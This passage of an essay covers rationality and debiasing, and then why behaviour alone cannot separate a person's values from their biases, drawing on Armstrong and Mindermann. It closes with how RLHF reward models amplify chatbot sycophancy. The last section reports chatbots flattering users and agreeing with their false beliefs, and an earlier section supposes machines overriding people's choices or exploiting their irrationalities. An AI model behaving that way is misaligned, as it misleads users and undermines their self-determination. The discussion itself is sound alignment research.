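Gigerenzer's examples conflict less with Tversky and Kahneman's view than they may seem to, since Tversky and Kahneman also said that heuristics generally work well. But the examples do show that a systematic departure from a formal standard doesn't by itself prove that someone should think differently. That also depends on whether she has an alternative that would work better in the situations she faces.

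### Counting the cost of thought

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turn this idea into a general method. They ask which way of thinking would be best for a mind with particular limits. They value a way of thinking s at E[u(s)] − c(s), where E[u(s)] is the expected utility of the choices it leads to and c(s) is the utility lost to the time and effort it takes. Ordinary expected utility theory leaves out c(s).

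Anchoring on a first guess can look like an error but be sensible once the time spent thinking is taken into account. Suppose a man's first guess is 40 units too low, and each moment of thought halves the gap. The first moment brings him 20 units closer, the second 10 and the third 5. If he values each moment as much as 8 units of accuracy, he should stop after two, when he is still 10 units too low. His final guesses will always err in the same direction as his first guesses, even though he thinks for as long as he should.

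Lieder and Griffiths say that such models can reconcile the mind's most impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality. The models give the defender of debiasing an ideal that a human brain could in principle meet, since it is the best use of that same brain. Some biases are still errors by this standard, including the woman's planning fallacy, because she can check her log in a minute and loses whole evenings to her bad estimates. Anchoring may be sensible when someone guesses the price of a sandwich but a serious mistake when he buys a house.

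Under the new ideal, working out the best way to think can take more thought than the original problem. The man with the list had to know how good the flats were likely to be and how much he minded visiting them before he could choose 80 as his standard. Experience may teach people good shortcuts without any calculation, but it can also leave them with poor ones, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect even by their standard. A researcher who can freely choose how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking can also make almost any behaviour look optimal.

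Resource-rational analysis therefore mostly changes what counts as an error. This is an improvement, because nobody should blame people for failing to do the impossible. But the analysis takes a person's utilities as given. We can use it to work out when the man should stop looking at flats, but not whether he should care more about a short journey to work or a garden.

### The life of a saint

Even if a brain could do everything that full rationality requires, we might not want to live that way. The best-known argument of this kind is about morality. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that.

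Wolf describes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in making others happy. The Rational Saint wants much the same things as the rest of us, but sacrifices them out of duty. Both would spend their time on work such as feeding the hungry, which would leave none for Victorian novels, the oboe or a better backhand. Some good qualities would also conflict with a saint's attitudes. A sarcastic wit requires some resignation to people's faults, but a saint has to keep looking for the best in people. Wolf doubts that a saint could laugh at a Marx Brothers film with a clear conscience.

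Wolf distinguishes moral saints from Olympic swimmers, who also give up a great deal. A swimmer's passion is stronger than her other desires, while a saint treats the desire to be as good as possible as having authority over all the others. Wolf's complaint is therefore not only that saints' lives are not well rounded. When the Loving Saint cheerfully gives up his fishing trip, she wonders whether he ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love it, but she suspects him of self-hatred or a morbid fear of damnation. She thinks that both saints lack an identifiable personal self, or deny that they have one.

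Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints, such as St Francis and Gandhi, are unlike Wolf's. They are far from bland and often have great personal magnetism. But Adams also concludes that they are not exactly moral saints in Wolf's sense, so his examples do not refute her, though they do show that we can easily be wrong about how dull a life of extreme devotion would be.

### Coherence without altruism

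Wolf's argument applies directly to Turchin's rational person, whose values are altruistic as well as coherent. But her altruism does not follow from her coherence. Suppose a person's utility is x + wy, where x measures how well things go for her and y how well they go for everybody else. If w is very large, she is close to a saint. If w is 0, she is an egoist, and if it is −1, she would accept a loss herself if it made others lose more. Whatever the value of w, she can rank gambles by their expected utility, so she satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

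So Wolf's case against selflessness does not count against the proposal, but her argument is broader. She finds the same loss of a personal self in the thoroughgoing egoist and in the person who lives only for beauty, because a single value dominates their lives too. *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* (Buss, 2022) quotes a similar remark by the philosopher John Rawls, that making all our aims serve one end does not strictly break any principle of rational choice but still strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad".

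Rationalists can answer that they have never recommended a life with one value. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are many and complex, and that nobody can reduce them to a single one such as happiness. In one of his examples, a man wishes that his aged mother were out of a burning building. A machine that took the wish literally might get her out by blowing up the building. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, among many other things he did not think to mention. A coherent person can care about all of these things, and about the oboe and the Marx Brothers, because a utility function can include any number of values.

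The unbiased agent would have to accept some trade-offs that sound shocking. The continuity axiom implies that a mother who prefers a slightly nicer afternoon to an ordinary one would accept some tiny risk to her daughter's life for it. But mothers already accept such a risk whenever they drive a child to the swimming pool. Most of them would be upset if somebody asked them to calculate how much risk a nicer afternoon is worth, which suggests that the calculation seems more inhuman than the choice.

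### One thought too many

Much of the British philosopher Bernard Williams's work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who badly needs a job. A laboratory will hire him to work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more enthusiastically.

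A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they add to everyone's happiness, would probably tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this treats George's opposition to weapons, a commitment around which he has built his life, as just one more preference to add up with everybody else's. If George has to set it aside whenever the total favours doing so, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity.

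This is a strong objection to utilitarianism, but it does not show that coherence is inhuman. George can consistently care about who makes the weapons as well as how many there are. If he ranks "another chemist makes them" above "I make them", he can turn down the job without violating any axiom. Debiasing would only make sure he knew what would happen if he refused.

Another of Williams's arguments comes closer to the proposal. Many of the qualities that people prize in one another, such as spontaneity, do not involve calculation. He argues that nobody can truly have such a quality while reassuring himself that it is for the best. In one of his examples, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If he thinks not only that she is his wife, but also that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Wolf uses the phrase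 against utilitarians who allow themselves hobbies only if these add to general happiness. She says that only weak and rather peculiar passions could survive on such terms.

The woman at the office could also have one thought too many. She might leave at six because her daughter is waiting, or because she has calculated that bedtime has a higher expected utility than another hour of work. She makes the same choice either way, but her daughter would probably prefer that she made it for the first reason.

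Rationalists answer that their standard applies to what people believe and choose, and doesn't require them to calculate before every act of affection. The woman can satisfy the axioms by simply going home. She doesn't have to feel less, either. Yudkowsky has written that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on mistaken thinking. By this test, terror at a harmless noise on an aeroplane is irrational, but grief for a friend who has died is not. After debiasing, the woman could be as attached to her daughter as before and could be at her bedside more reliably.

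This answers the charge that the rational person must be cold. But debiasing methods add thoughts, some of which are out of place. Valentine Smith lost nothing by applying goal factoring to his grading. A mother who applied it to bedtime might note that stories help with vocabulary and a regular routine helps with sleep. She would presumably refuse to press a magic button that achieved these goals without her, because she wants to be there herself. The technique would then have worked as it should, but she might still feel that she should not have been looking for a substitute.

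### Ideals that conflict

Wolf and Williams mostly object to a single value or a habit of calculation, whereas Buss's argument is about coherence itself. She thinks that coherence is good, other things being equal, but that people would sometimes have to give up too much to become more coherent.

Buss's argument starts from personal ideals, such as being a good enough mother, friend or teacher. These need not be admirable, and she allows that someone might aim to be a good enough Mafiosa. A person's ideals make some facts look to her like reasons and others like requirements. A mother may see her son's wish for a new bicycle as a reason to buy one without feeling obliged to. But if her own mother is ill, she feels she has to help.

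Buss contrasts this with what philosophers call a normative fetishist, whose only aim is to do whatever she has sufficient reason to do. If this person saw her wife drowning, she would need a general principle to work out that it mattered. Buss compares her to someone who can't see that one line is longer than another and has to measure both.

Coherence helps people to work out what their ideals require. A mother who wants to be kind will consider this alongside her other ideals when her son asks what she thinks of his art project. But she can reinterpret an ideal only so far. Suppose a woman can save a small child's life only by calling her stupid and ugly, taking away her favourite things, locking her in a dark room and ignoring her cries. She should do it, but Buss thinks that she still breaks a requirement of kindness, even though she has an overriding reason to. This differs from saying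 that the treatment isn't really unkind in the circumstances, or that it is unkind but the woman does nothing she ought not to do. She can reasonably feel guilt, as well as regret that the situation arose.

The woman could escape such conflicts by telling herself each time that her sense of having broken a requirement was an illusion, but she would then be alienated from her own ideals. Or she could hold only commitments she was ready to revise whenever they got in the way, which would leave her with what Buss calls "a pitifully attenuated identity". A critic might say that the fault lies in having so many different ideals. Buss answers that the critic's ideal is inhuman, since nearly all of us have such a mixture, and that it would be a worse way for any rational agent to be, human or not.

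A referee for the journal asked why a real commitment could not be endlessly flexible. Buss answers that there may be endless ways to sit on a chair, but some postures still don't count as sitting on it. Similarly, some ways of treating a child don't count as being a good enough mother. She admits that this will not convince someone who sees commitments differently.

Buss and the decision theorists mean different things by coherence, so her argument does not show that a person with coherent preferences must be inhuman. The woman who frightens the child to save her has no doubt about which action is better. She may rank every option without a gap or a cycle and still feel guilty about the one she takes. Buss's argument does show that this guilt need not be a bias. A debiaser who treated it as a leftover error, on the grounds that the woman had made the right choice, would remove part of what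 being kind means to her.

The argument bears more on step 5 when someone has to change her values to make her preferences consistent. Buss quotes the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that perfect consistency could require "deleting core components of one's personality". How much someone would lose depends on the inconsistency. Someone who settles on $5 as the value of a mug loses nothing important, but the woman at the office would lose a great deal if she could make her preferences consistent only by no longer caring about her work. She might reasonably prefer to rank bedtime and work differently on Monday and Thursday.

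### Wanting to be better than human

A rationalist could accept that the unbiased agent is not human and ask why that should matter. People have always tried to overcome their limits, for example by wearing glasses, writing lists and asking friends to hide their cigarettes. Turchin himself mentions the transhumanist idea that being human means wanting to overcome human limitations, including our inborn values.

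This is a good answer to anyone who finds trying to debias oneself unnatural. It does not show that the result would be good, because a very human wish can be for something terrible. Many people in mourning wish never to feel such grief again, but few would choose to be someone who couldn't grieve for a child.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test makes the rationalist's challenge more precise. People who oppose reducing human bias rarely want to increase it, so they need to explain why the present amount is best. There seems to be no such explanation for bad estimates of time, and less bias would be better. Wolf, Williams and Buss do offer one for the pull of conflicting commitments. If that pull were much weaker, people would care less about each thing they love, and if it were much stronger, they would be unable to act.

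### A standard that nobody meets

No human brain could be the unbiased agent, but that is a weak objection to using the agent as a standard. Nobody can draw a perfectly straight line by hand, yet we can still see that one line is straighter than another. The objection is a serious problem only if the proposal includes a promise that people will reach the standard, as Turchin's version does.

But getting closer to a standard in one respect is not always an improvement. Suppose a man is thinking of starting a business that has an even chance of gaining him $100,000 or losing him $80,000. On average he would gain $10,000, and on reflection he thinks he should decide by the average. In practice, two biases lead him to count losses double and to put his chance of success at 70 per cent. In thousands of dollars, the business seems to be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 160 = 22 to him, so he starts it,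 which is the right decision. If a course removes only his overconfidence, the business will seem to be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 160 = −30, and he will turn it down.

Similarly, a chess computer's best move may depend on a precise sequence of replies that no human would find, so a club player who copies it can end up worse off than with a simpler move. The computer still evaluates the position more accurately than the player does, but he can rely on its recommendation only when he can follow the move up.

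The claim that the unbiased agent would lack what makes life worth having, by contrast, is about whether we should want to meet the standard at all. Wolf thinks that people who followed moral theories perfectly would be unattractive, but that their flaws need not be flaws in the theories. She rejects instead the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. A defender of debiasing can say the same about rationality, and use expected utility theory to check particular choices without treating its perfect follower as a model of how to live.

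This defence requires someone to decide where the checking should stop. Wolf doubts that any higher theory could tell us how moral to be, and we are no more likely to find one that tells us how coherent to be. The woman at the office can correct her estimates as far as time allows, since nothing she cares about depends on their being wrong. But if she leaves a client without help so that she can get home for bedtime, and feels guilty even though she would do it again, she has to judge for herself whether she would be better off without the guilt.

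## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

The woman at the office can ask herself whether her guilt is worth keeping, but anyone else who wants to help her has to start from what she does. According to Step 3, an outside observer can tell her biases from her values, yet her two colleagues looked at the same late evenings and disagreed about which was which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of someone's behaviour cannot by itself settle such a disagreement.

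In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer records what someone does and infers what that person is trying to achieve, usually so that it can help. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But many human errors are systematic, and a machine that assumes they are random will mistake a repeated error for something the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann worked on this problem at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. The institute describes their question as how much harder the task becomes when the machine also has to learn the person's biases.

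### The planner and the reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann use three mathematical objects to describe a person. The policy, π, lists what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how good it is for that person. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those values and habits of thought would behave exactly as this person does.

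The observer in the model knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to every action. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the policy also covers people who change with experience. The observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add no information. The remaining question is whether the observer can infer p and R from π.

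The model also assumes that the person has a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, because some values may be impossible to measure against each other and people often construct their preferences as they go along. Joe, who had no exact rate for trading health against pleasure, would be hard to describe with a single reward function. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to someone whose values are exact.

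### A man who smokes when he is tired

Suppose a man smokes whenever he is tired and never when he is rested. His policy has only two entries. Here are four readings of him, with the reward that each gives to smoking and abstaining:

| Reading | Tired, smokes | Tired, abstains | Rested, smokes | Rested, abstains | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
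| Anti-rational planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Smokes when tired and abstains when rested, whatever the rewards |
| Weak self-control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward when rested, but always smokes when tired |

Four explanations predict the same behaviour in a man who smokes when he is tired but not when he is rested. He could be a perfect planner who likes smoking when he is tired, dislikes it when he is rested and always does what suits him. He could be anti-rational and always do the opposite of what he wants. He could be indifferent, wanting nothing and simply behaving this way. Most people would choose the fourth explanation, that he has weak self-control and would rather not smoke at all but gives in when he is tired.

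A machine designed to help him would act differently in each case. On tired evenings, it would leave his cigarettes within reach if he were a perfect planner and hide them if he had weak self-control. If he were anti-rational, it would hide them when he was tired and urge him to smoke when he was rested. If he were indifferent, any of these actions would suit him equally well.

A fifth reading is more plausible than the absurd ones. Perhaps the man would like to smoke all the time, but when he is rested he has the energy to worry about what his neighbours think, so he abstains. When he is tired, he stops worrying and does what he wants. This reading is the reverse of weak self-control, because it treats the evening cigarettes as his real choice and the abstinence as his mistake.

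### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

The man's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any claim about his values. Suppose someone claims that the only thing he values is smoking while rested. His behaviour is consistent with this, even though he never smokes while rested, because a planner could produce that same behaviour whatever he valued.

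Banning planners that ignore their input would not solve the problem. A planner could return the optimal policy for every reward function except the one under discussion, and return the man's actual policy for that one. It would respond to its input in almost every case and still fit his behaviour. To exclude it, we would have to assume that people don't go wrong in such a peculiar way, which is a claim about planners that the man's behaviour cannot support.

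We can see the same thing in terms of probability. To learn about R from π, an observer has to know how likely π would be if R were the man's reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner, before seeing any behaviour. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that weak self-control is twice as likely to explain the man's smoking as a secret wish to smoke all day. Both explanations predict his behaviour with certainty, so the observer should still think weak self-control exactly twice as likely after seeing every cigarette he ever smokes.

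Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour might not determine a reward function, but neither is as serious. Doubling every reward, or adding one to all of them, leaves the best action unchanged, which is harmless because the person's ranking of the options also stays the same. Behaviour in one setting may also fit several sets of values, as when a man buys the only sandwich in the shop, but an observer can learn more by watching him in shops with more choice. Further observation would not help with the smoker, because the observer already knows what he would do in every setting.

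Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. Here the man's behaviour is a fact about what is, while his reward function determines what ought to happen.

### How badly a machine could do

A machine that doesn't know someone's reward function might still look for a cautious policy that would be tolerable whatever the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such caution has limits by citing a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied machines that receive corrupted information about their rewards.

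The theorem concerns regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under a reward function R. The regret of π is the highest V of any policy minus V(π). Let W be the gap in V between the best and worst policies when R is chosen to make that gap as large as possible.

- Under R, the regret of π is best − V(π).
- Under −R, every total changes sign, so the policy that was worst becomes the best. The regret of π is now V(π) − worst.
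- If we add the two, V(π) cancels out and leaves best − worst, which is W.

Since the two regrets add up to W, at least one must be W/2 or more. Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour, because every reward function does. So whatever the machine does, the person might have values on which its regret is at least half the maximum.

Suppose a machine controls whether the man can smoke on ten occasions, and each cigarette is worth −1 to him and each abstention 1. The possible totals run from −10 to 10, so W is 20. If the machine stops him from smoking on seven occasions, his total is 7 − 3 = 4, which is 6 short of the best. If his values are the reverse, his total with the same seven abstentions is −4, which is 14 short. Allowing five cigarettes would limit the shortfall to 10 in both cases, and no other number would reduce it in both.

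This result covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a machine is likely to do so badly. A machine with good grounds for thinking one reading more probable could do much better on average, but it could not have got those grounds from the man's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope that weak self-control is a simpler explanation of a man's behaviour than the idea that he always does the opposite of what he wants.

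Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for a real person's whole policy is a million bits long. No reading of that person can be much shorter, because adding a few lines to apply its planner to its reward function would give a program for the policy. The perfect-planner reading is only slightly longer than the policy's shortest program. A few lines turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and a few more add the rule "take the highest reward". If those lines add a hundred bits, the whole reading is 1,000,100 bits long. The anti-rational and indifferent readings are about as short.

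Two parts of this argument have been proved. The absurd readings are always nearly as simple as the simplest possible reading, and every reading has a counterpart of nearly the same length, with the opposite values and a reversed planner. A programmer can record how good each option is and pick the highest score, or record how bad each option is and pick the lowest, and the two programs will be about the same length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether the smoker wants to give up or wants to smoke all day.

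Both proofs assume a reasonable programming language, which for Armstrong and Mindermann means one where these conversions take only short programs. They need this condition because somebody could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stood for the sensible reading and every other reading took pages of code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the conversions are short in all the usual languages. Taking the highest reward, for example, needs little more than a loop.

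The remaining claim is that the sensible reading is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. They could hardly prove it without an exact definition of a sensible reading, and finding one would more or less solve the problem.

Their best argument uses anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose a woman would pay $12 for a box of chocolates after thinking of a low number and $20 after thinking of a high one. Both prices are part of her policy. But a sensible reading also has to include what the chocolates are really worth to her, which might be $12, $16 or $20, and her policy doesn't contain that figure. A full reading needs an enormous number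 of such additions, and each makes it longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people make these additions differently. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers to Allais's problem were rational. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A complete reading of someone would therefore also reflect whoever produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one, though they accept that this failure proves nothing.

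Someone could reply that a person's brain really does contain goals and bad habits, so the shortest program for the policy may already describe them, and the sensible reading would add almost no length. The proofs do not exclude this. Under the standard way of favouring simplicity, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so an advantage of only 30 bits would make the sensible reading about a billion times as probable as an absurd one. But nobody has shown that it has any such advantage. The mirror-image reading, in which the program's goals are things the person tries and fails to avoid, would also still fit equally well.

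Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the perfect-planner reading, which seems slow to run because it has to check every action against the policy, but not the indifferent reading, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Others have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complicated. This would exclude all the absurd readings in the table, but it would still allow one in which the smoker is indifferent when he is tired and a perfect planner when he is rested.

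### Looking inside the brain

The theorem covers only behaviour, so an observer who could also study the man's brain might do better. In his post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong accepts that we might learn more from the brain's wiring, but says we would need extra assumptions to interpret it.

His example is a simple machine called H, which can press two buttons. It starts by pressing button 0 repeatedly. If an outsider presses a third button, X, H switches to button 1, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. This is H's complete program, yet we can describe H's preferences in three ways. It may want to press button 0, in which case X is like forced brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

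Several readers objected that H is a poor model of a person. One thought even a thermostat had more claim to goals, and another asked what a retractable pen wants when somebody clicks it. The sensible answer is nothing, and the same may be true of H. A reader also suggested that it makes sense to say an agent has a reward function when it predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one that scores highest, as a chess program does. On this view, two agents could behave identically even though only one of them has values.

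Armstrong replied that the same question arises with chess programs. If a program goes to great lengths to keep its bishops, keeping them may be its goal, or its goal may be to win and its estimate of their worth may be faulty. Its code might contain a large number next to the word "bishop" in either case.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where looking inside the agent does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat. But Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair, and wants him to enjoy a big win. The two reward functions are exact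 opposites, but both lead her to call.

If we could read the program that Alice follows, we might find one of two versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone could tell which Alice wanted money, provided that labels such as "chance of winning" meant what they appear to mean. But the brain has no such labels, so somebody would have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. Philosophers call this the problem of symbol grounding.

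In practice, we would watch Alice on other evenings, when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we would usually learn what she wanted this way, but only because we already assume a lot about how people act on their wishes.

The reply from brain science is therefore partly right. Brain science could reveal that the smoker has a craving when he is tired and plans to stop when he is rested, which would be strong evidence against the reading that he is indifferent. It is less useful for deciding whether he wants to give up or wants to smoke all day, because on both readings he has a craving and something that holds it back. A scan could show which process was active when he lit the cigarette, but we would still have to decide which of the two represented his values.

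### The assumptions people share

People judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations, and nobody learned them from observing behaviour.

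A single assumption of this kind can rule out all of these explanations except weak self-control. Suppose that people choose worse when they are tired than when they are rested. The perfect planner chooses equally well in both states, the anti-rational planner chooses equally badly, and the indifferent man has nothing to lose in either. The man who wants to smoke all day chooses worse when he is rested.

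Tired people make more mistakes in arithmetic, which seems to support this assumption. But arithmetic has right answers that we can check without knowing what anyone wants. We are assuming that tiredness affects the choice to have a cigarette in the same way as it affects a sum, and a man who finds it easier to be himself after a long day would disagree.

In the discussion of his post *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong says he takes hope from how much people's judgements overlap. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, not as a preference for paying more after thinking of a high number. Almost everyone also thinks people are less rational when drunk, although drink can suppress some irrational tendencies, such as a fear of company. A machine built on these shared judgements would probably handle the painkillers and the planning fallacy well.

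A reader of that post imagined "simple John", who sleeps, picks flowers or kills cats according to a random number generator in his head, though neither he nor anyone else knows this. The reader asked whether an observer would realise that John has no values or would invent some for him. Armstrong answered that a machine would have to project ordinary human features onto John, would find him hard to interpret, and would probably settle on something like "crazy basic human". The shared assumptions that help us interpret typical people can mislead us about anyone who isn't typical.

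Another reader suggested assuming only that people learn. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket might at first put the cricket in its mouth and cry, but by the fiftieth time it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. We can infer that it prefers the cupcake without assuming that it was ever fully rational, and we can start to treat smiles as a sign that it is getting what it wants. Assuming that people learn is much weaker than assuming that they plan perfectly, and it suits the woman who gradually learns how long her tasks take. But if the smoker smokes more each year because of nicotine, an observer who assumed he was learning would conclude that he had discovered how much he likes smoking.

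Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. People in one place may agree that a son who gives up his career to look after his parents is making a mistake, while people elsewhere agree that he has his priorities right. A machine could learn both sets of judgements, but someone would have to tell it which set to apply to him.

### What people say about their own mistakes

The obvious way to avoid imposing other people's assumptions on the smoker is to ask him what he wants. If he says that he wants to stop and hates himself for giving in, most of us would think that settles what he values.

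However, the smoker's statements are also behaviour. His policy covers everything he does in every situation, including how he answers questions, so the theorem applies to what he says as well as to his smoking. If he wants to smoke all day, he might be ashamed to admit it and say that he wants to stop. *What are biases anyway* points out that inferring preferences from choices requires assuming that the person is fully rational, and inferring them from statements requires assuming that the statements are accurate.

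This second assumption is often reasonable, and Armstrong has tried to make it more precise. According to Turchin's survey *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Armstrong proposes that feelings and expressions of regret contain true information about a person's reward function. A smoker who wakes up wishing he had not smoked would then be revealing something about his values, and the perfect-planner reading would be hard to maintain. Elsewhere Armstrong suggests defining a person's reward function as the one they model themselves as having.

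Turchin objects that somebody could suffer from "hyper-regret disorder" and regret every choice, so their regret would not show what they wanted. This case is unusual, and an observer could allow for it by ignoring regret that never varies. Ordinary people are harder to interpret because their regrets change with their situation. The smoker may regret his cigarettes in the morning, and regret at a party that he has become so careful. Joe's regrets about the cake shifted in the same way.

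Turchin objects to relying on people's models of themselves, saying that most people don't have anything close to a complete model of their own values. Some may also object to anyone extracting their values, and would deny a correct description. Armstrong shares this worry in *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, where he observes that many people would reject on principle whatever a machine told them they wanted, because they dislike being told.

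The framing of a question can also create the answer. Armstrong imagines a woman who has never thought about liposuction. If she first hears of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, she will oppose it, but if she first hears of it as a way for efficient people to save effort, she will not object. He suggests that the machine should estimate how her views would develop naturally, without undue influence from the machine. He admits that he has not yet fully defined what counts as natural development, and that the definition is vital.

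Asking people still works well when they are clear about what they want and have no reason to mislead us. If the woman at the office says she meant to be home by seven and misjudged the work, we can usually believe her. Doing so means assuming, beyond what her behaviour shows, that her sincere account of her own mistakes is a good guide to them. This assumption is normative, and most people would want others to make it about them.

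### Whether a machine should separate them at all

Separating biases from preferences requires many assumptions, which could be avoided by not separating them. Turchin reports in a single sentence that Armstrong suggested this, on the grounds that an advanced AI would find easy ways to overcome biases. Turchin replies that the AI could overcome preferences by the same means.

His answer is strong. Suppose a machine learns that a message at nine in the evening helps the smoker overcome his craving, and that a similar message could help him overcome his wish to stop. If the machine has no record of which is the obstacle and which is the aim, its skill at changing his behaviour gives it no reason to steer him towards quitting rather than smoking.

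There is some reason not to separate values from biases, though. A machine that treated the evening cigarettes as part of what the man wanted would at least let him smoke them, while one that classed them as errors could increase his reward by taking the decision away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in their model, a machine that best served an irrational person's reward function would often override that person's choices, and they admit that the model does not yet account for self-determination.

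In later statements, Armstrong himself favours separating values from biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a machine trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then work to satisfy them. It might, for example, supply the tired smoker with more cigarettes. They also warn that a machine that identifies the irrationalities correctly could exploit them. A company that knew exactly when the smoker's resolve gave way could send him an advertisement at that moment.

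Armstrong (2022) concludes in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* that machines at every level of power do better to learn preferences labelled as preferences than biases labelled as biases. Some danger would remain because, according to Gorman and Armstrong, a machine will inevitably learn something about people's irrationalities while it learns their values. Somebody must also supply the labels. The smoker could do so by telling the machine that the evening cigarettes are the mistake, provided that its designers have instructed it to accept what he says.

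## What can be learned from human choices and ratings in practice

The smoker can label his evening cigarettes as a mistake, but companies that train chatbots seldom ask people for such labels. They mostly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Their choice shows which answer they preferred, but not whether they preferred it because it was right, kind, short or merely confident.

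### Learning from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company first builds a reward model, a program that scores answers, and adjusts it until the scores fit people's choices as closely as possible. It then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much its writing changes.

To connect scores with choices, reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), then:

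P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have the same score, each wins half of the comparisons between them. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 per cent.

The formula treats raters as people who choose the better answer except for random slips. If they get tired and slip more often, the gaps between the scores shrink, but the better answers still score higher. The formula has no separate term for a habit that pushes most raters the same way, so its effect becomes part of the score.

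Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally good, but one seems a point better to raters because it sounds more confident. It wins 73 per cent of comparisons. Its share of wins will typically be within about four percentage points of that figure after 100 comparisons, and within about half a percentage point after 10,000. More comparisons therefore give the company a more precise estimate that the confident answer is one point better, although the two are equally good. If the hesitant answer were more accurate, and raters valued that accuracy at half a point, it would still lose 62 per cent of the time.

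Training the chatbot then enlarges the error, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the company pushes for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A chatbot that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the confident one 73 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 95 per cent with β = 3.

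### Flattery

The best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to favour answers that match the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

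Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They added a false suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as a wrong answer that the user thought might be right. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

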